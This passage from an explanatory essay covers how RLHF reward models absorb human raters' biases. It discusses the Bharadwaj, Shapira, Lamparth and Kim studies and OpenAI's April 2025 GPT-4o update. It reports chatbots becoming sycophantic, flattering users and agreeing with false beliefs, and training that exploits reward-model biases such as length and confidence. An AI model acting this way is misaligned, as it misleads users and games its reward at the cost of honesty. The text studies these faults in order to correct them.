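Pay has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues told their error-checkers to look facts up, and paid £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median earnings across their experiments were over £13 an hour, and at that rate a checker spent less than three minutes reading the prompt and both answers and checking both for each type of error. It isn't surprising that they reported so few mistakes, and a confident tone gives a hurried checker a reason to stop looking for them.

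Instructions can change what approval measures. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had checked for errors, and in almost every case these scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the scores of people who had only given an overall rating. Looking for mistakes first evidently makes them count for more, though some of the increase may come from the same person supplying both numbers. A company can cheaply have its annotators check for errors first, but it can't do this with ordinary users, who only choose whether to press a button.

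Unlike annotators, ordinary users find out whether an answer was correct. A programmer learns whether the code runs, and a cook learns whether the sloe gin is good. But by then they have usually given their thumbs-up, and few people go back to an old conversation to withdraw it.

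## What happens when models are trained on approval

If a cook gives a chatbot's sloe gin recipe a thumbs-up and later discovers that it was wrong, the rating may already be in a company's training data. A chatbot trained with a reward model learns to produce whatever raises that model's score, which may not be what raised people's ratings.

### Rewarding a feature that moved no rater

Developers fit a reward model to predict raters' choices, so it can reward any feature that helps with the prediction. For example, raters might choose correct answers and ignore headings, but if correct answers have headings more often, the reward model can still learn to reward headings, which are much easier to detect than a mistake in a proof. If the answer with headings wins 65% of the pairs in which only one answer has them, a reward model that has learned nothing else will give headings a bonus of about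 0.6 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. A chatbot trained on its scores would learn to add headings whether or not its answers were correct.

An experiment on this reward model would correctly find that headings cause higher scores, even though headings had no effect on any rater. A reward model can also give too much weight to a feature that raters liked only slightly, or miss one that they cared about a great deal.

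### Five features tested on people and on models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested people and models on the same pairs of answers. They made the pairs by rewriting twice, and the answers in each pair differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, technical jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The sycophancy questions stated an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness questions were research questions that call for specific answers. Four reward models trained on the same public collection of choices scored the pairs, and three commercial language models judged them.

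The models chose the answer with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier answer in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority view among three people in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness (over 50% for each) and least about lists (about 13%), which people also liked. People chose sycophantic answers in about 50% of pairs, the reward models slightly less often, and the commercial judges in roughly 75% to 85%.

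The 39.4% is hard to interpret because even a perfect reward model can disagree with the majority. If a feature gives every answer that has it a 55% chance of winning a person's vote, a reward model that has learned this exactly will score the answer with the feature higher in every pair. A majority of three people will choose that answer only about 57% of the time, so the model will disagree with them in about 43% of pairs. People could also declare a tie, and the formula counts any pair without a majority for the feature as a vote against it.

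The direction of the preferences is better evidence. On average, people mildly disliked these features, while a strong reward model tended to score answers higher when they had more of them. The correlation between having more of a feature and being the preferred answer averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

The reward models' training data suggest where some of the difference came from. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used lists, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. In the controlled pairs, lists had a stronger link with people's choices than in the training data, and jargon had a weaker one. Jargon may therefore have won in the training data partly because of what came with it, as headings did in the example above. (People may also notice a feature more when it is the only thing that differs.)

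To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They trained the models on these new pairs, with the original winner still marked as the winner, and on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

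These pairs train a reward model to penalise a feature whether or not people like it. The reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, so penalising lists moved the models away from people's preferences, probably for no good reason. But a developer may want a reward model to favour sycophancy less than people do, and moving away from people's preferences would then be a success.

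### Overcorrection towards short answers

Several newer reward models penalise length instead of rewarding it. *One Bias After Another* tested how often five reward models scored correct answers to school maths questions above incorrect ones. Each question had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove length bias, chose the correct answer less often when it was the long version.

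A developer could easily miss that a model overcorrects for length. The researchers class Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, among those that overcorrect, but its scores on a general benchmark still rose with answer length (a rank correlation of 0.27). The longer answers in the benchmark may have been better. A developer who looked only at the correlation might add a length penalty to a model that already penalizes length too much.

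Other biases persist in the newer models. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with a hedge. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, it preferred answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

To correct these biases, the researchers found the direction in a reward model's internal numbers that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the biases towards long answers and unhedged statements, and the effect of an answer's position in a list, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a percentage point of its original 70.1%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. We might expect this, since agreement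 is a fault only when the user is wrong.

### How training amplifies agreement

A modest tilt in a reward model can cause a large change in a chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and let r be the answer's reward. Training usually raises reward while keeping the chatbot close to its original version. In the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger pressure to raise reward. The share of answers that agree with the user then changes by

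$$\frac{\text{Cov}(A,\; e^{\beta r})}{E[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the original chatbot's answers. Training therefore increases agreement if the answers that agree tend to be the ones with large values of exp(βr). When the pressure is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward:

$$E[r \mid A=1] > E[r \mid A=0]$$

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point more than corrections. After training, it will agree 54% of the time if β = 1 and 76% if β = 2. If it had never agreed before training, this ideal kind of training could not make it start, because there would be no agreeing answers to make more probable.

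Under strong pressure, a few extreme scores can outweigh the average. If every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5, agreeing answers average only 0.5. Weak pressure therefore reduces agreement. At β = 1, the pressure is strong enough that the rare 5s outweigh the lower average, and agreement rises.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in rewards back to raters. If Bradley–Terry describes the raters correctly and the reward model fits perfectly, the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairings of the two. This average can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten but only 0.1% of the time against the tenth, it wins 54% of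 choices overall, yet the average is about −0.3.

To test the mechanism, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. When the chatbot wrote more answers per prompt, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

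The same pressure therefore made the chatbot more truthful on most prompts, and the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the gaps. The test supports the link from rewards to behaviour but doesn't test the link from raters to rewards. For that link, Shapira and colleagues cite the association that Sharma and colleagues found in human choices.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would prevent training from increasing agreement. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers when the user is wrong, and in the 30% example the penalty is exactly one point. They haven't trained a model with this change. Doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement, including implied agreement, and a way to know when the user is wrong.

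Based on their theory, they conjecture that reward models will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief. A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI says the training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

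In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a fuller and more cautious account, saying that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have contributed to the problem in combination. According to this account, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback probably amplified the shift.

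The episode shows that a model trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can pass a company's standard tests, please users in a live trial and still be noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company gave the users' response more weight than its own testers' doubts.

OpenAI's two statements don't establish that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused the sycophancy. Adding any new signal can reduce the influence of the existing ones, so even a signal unrelated to flattery might have weakened those that kept it in check. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by training otherwise identical versions with the thumbs signal, without it, and with an unrelated signal of the same weight, but neither statement reports such a comparison. The statements also don't show that users gave answers a thumbs-up because of flattery.

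OpenAI first planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if people tired of flattery. But an affirming assistant stayed appealing throughout Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, so a longer-term measure of approval may reward the same behaviour. The company's later decision to test for sycophancy before each release is more promising because it doesn't rely on users to object.

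### When correcting one bias creates another

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model can try to remove it before training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that training may then exploit a different bias instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for length from its score:

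$$r' = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each version four times. As the penalty increased, answers became shorter, but other things changed as well:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
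| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear how the length penalty made answers more confident. The researchers think that once longer answers no longer earned more reward, training increased confidence instead. But hedging and working towards an answer both take up words, so a penalty on words might remove both even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Repeating the experiment with a reward model corrected for its bias against hedging would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked.

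A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the measure of sycophancy did not change significantly.

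Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of answers, which the researchers call the audit distribution. The researchers prove that no score calculated from this collection can reliably predict whether the correction will work, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. The result of training depends on which features occur together in the chatbot's own answers, and this may differ in the audit distribution.

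A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and a developer removes length from it. If the three features are normally distributed, the correction changes confidence after training by −β times the covariance of length and confidence in the original chatbot's answers, and the same rule holds for quality. With β = 1, four chatbots could give these results:

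| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers with more of another bias |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit collection are identical in all four cases, so every audit score is identical too.

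The proof doesn't show how often each outcome occurs in practice. It also relies on the audit answers differing from the original chatbot's. If the original chatbot wrote the audit answers, a developer could reweight them by exp(βr) to estimate the outcome, but the estimate would be unreliable if training favoured answers that the chatbot had rarely written.

Developers can distinguish the four outcomes by training models with and without the correction, then comparing their answers on quality and every unwanted feature they care about. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two starting models. To use less compute, developers can instead have a chatbot write many answers and see which one the corrected reward model picks.

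None of the 30 published mitigation studies the researchers reviewed reported the evidence needed to certify success by this standard. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, including two that the researchers retested. Twelve showed that answers improved after training, but not what happened to the other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality after training. These gaps don't mean the corrections failed. The standard is strict, because any change in another unwanted feature counts against a correction, even a fall in overconfidence.

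One of the retested corrections adjusts rewards using a curve fitted to reward and length. Training compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before. The correction had looked successful in an audit because it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled.

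### A causal correction for length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use rewritten answers to correct a reward model instead of subtracting a penalty. Their method has four steps:

1. Select pairs in which the preferred answer is clearly longer. They sampled 50,000 from a public collection.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites change the length and keep the meaning, and others change the content and keep the length.
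3. Look for flips. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A has been cut to the same length, its preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flip, which happened for 47% of pairs.
4. Retrain the reward model on the flipped comparisons, together with pairs in which an answer beats a worse version of the same length.

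They then trained chatbots based on OpenLLaMA-3B, some with the original reward model and others with the corrected one. The correction nearly halved the average length of the answers and raised the win rate against a fixed rival, as judged by a language model, from 28.5% to 32.6%. With AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, the correction raised the win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%.

Kim and colleagues examined a chatbot after training, which Lamparth and colleagues say many others have not done. But their main results cover length and win rates, not confidence, agreement or factual accuracy. The shorter answers may be more confident or more agreeable, and the language model judge may have scored them higher for it. Kim and colleagues also used only one starting model, and the proof shows that the same correction can have different results with another.

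The method assumes that when two answers are about the same length, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content. But as earlier sections showed, people and reward models also respond to formatting, agreement and tone. Rewrites meant to change only length can also change format, so if shortening an answer removes its list, the missing list may cause the preference to flip.

The labels are another weakness. Kim and colleagues replaced the original preference labels with a reward model's scores, so when they mark B as better than the shortened A, no person has confirmed it. They also tested the corrected reward model on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Its choices matched people's 49% of the time, up from 25%, but guessing would match 50%. The correction removed a strong bias toward longer answers but did not teach the model to recognise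 a good short answer.

### What a developer can do with the causes of approval

An estimate of a feature's effect on people gives a developer a target for the reward model. Suppose bold text adds 0.1 points to an answer's appeal to people on the Bradley–Terry scale and 0.4 points to its reward. The extra 0.3 is the reward model's mistake, and the developer can try to remove it. Whether to remove the remaining 0.1 depends on whether bold text helps readers. Without the human estimate, a developer can't separate the reward model's mistake from people's actual preference and may penalise something that people have good reason to like, as may have happened with lists.

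Knowing why people approve of a feature can also help developers collect better data. If raters accept confident errors because they have no time to check them, the developer can pay for more time. If raters reward agreement because they share the user's mistake, extra time may not help much, and it would be better to hire raters who know the subject.

An effect measured on a model's current answers doesn't predict how training will change them. In Yu and Rau's experiment, moderate affirmation raised people's opinion of an AI, but effusive praise usually lowered it. A reward model that has seen few effusive answers may keep adding points for each new compliment, and training would then push the chatbot towards effusive praise. The developer therefore has to measure people's responses again on the new model's answers and look for unintended changes in other features.

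Even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would reward flattery if people liked it. A developer who wants less flattery than users do has to build that preference into the reward and accept that some measures of approval may fall. Knowing what causes approval helps even less with errors that raters can't detect. The developer has to find those by running the code, checking an answer key or asking an expert.
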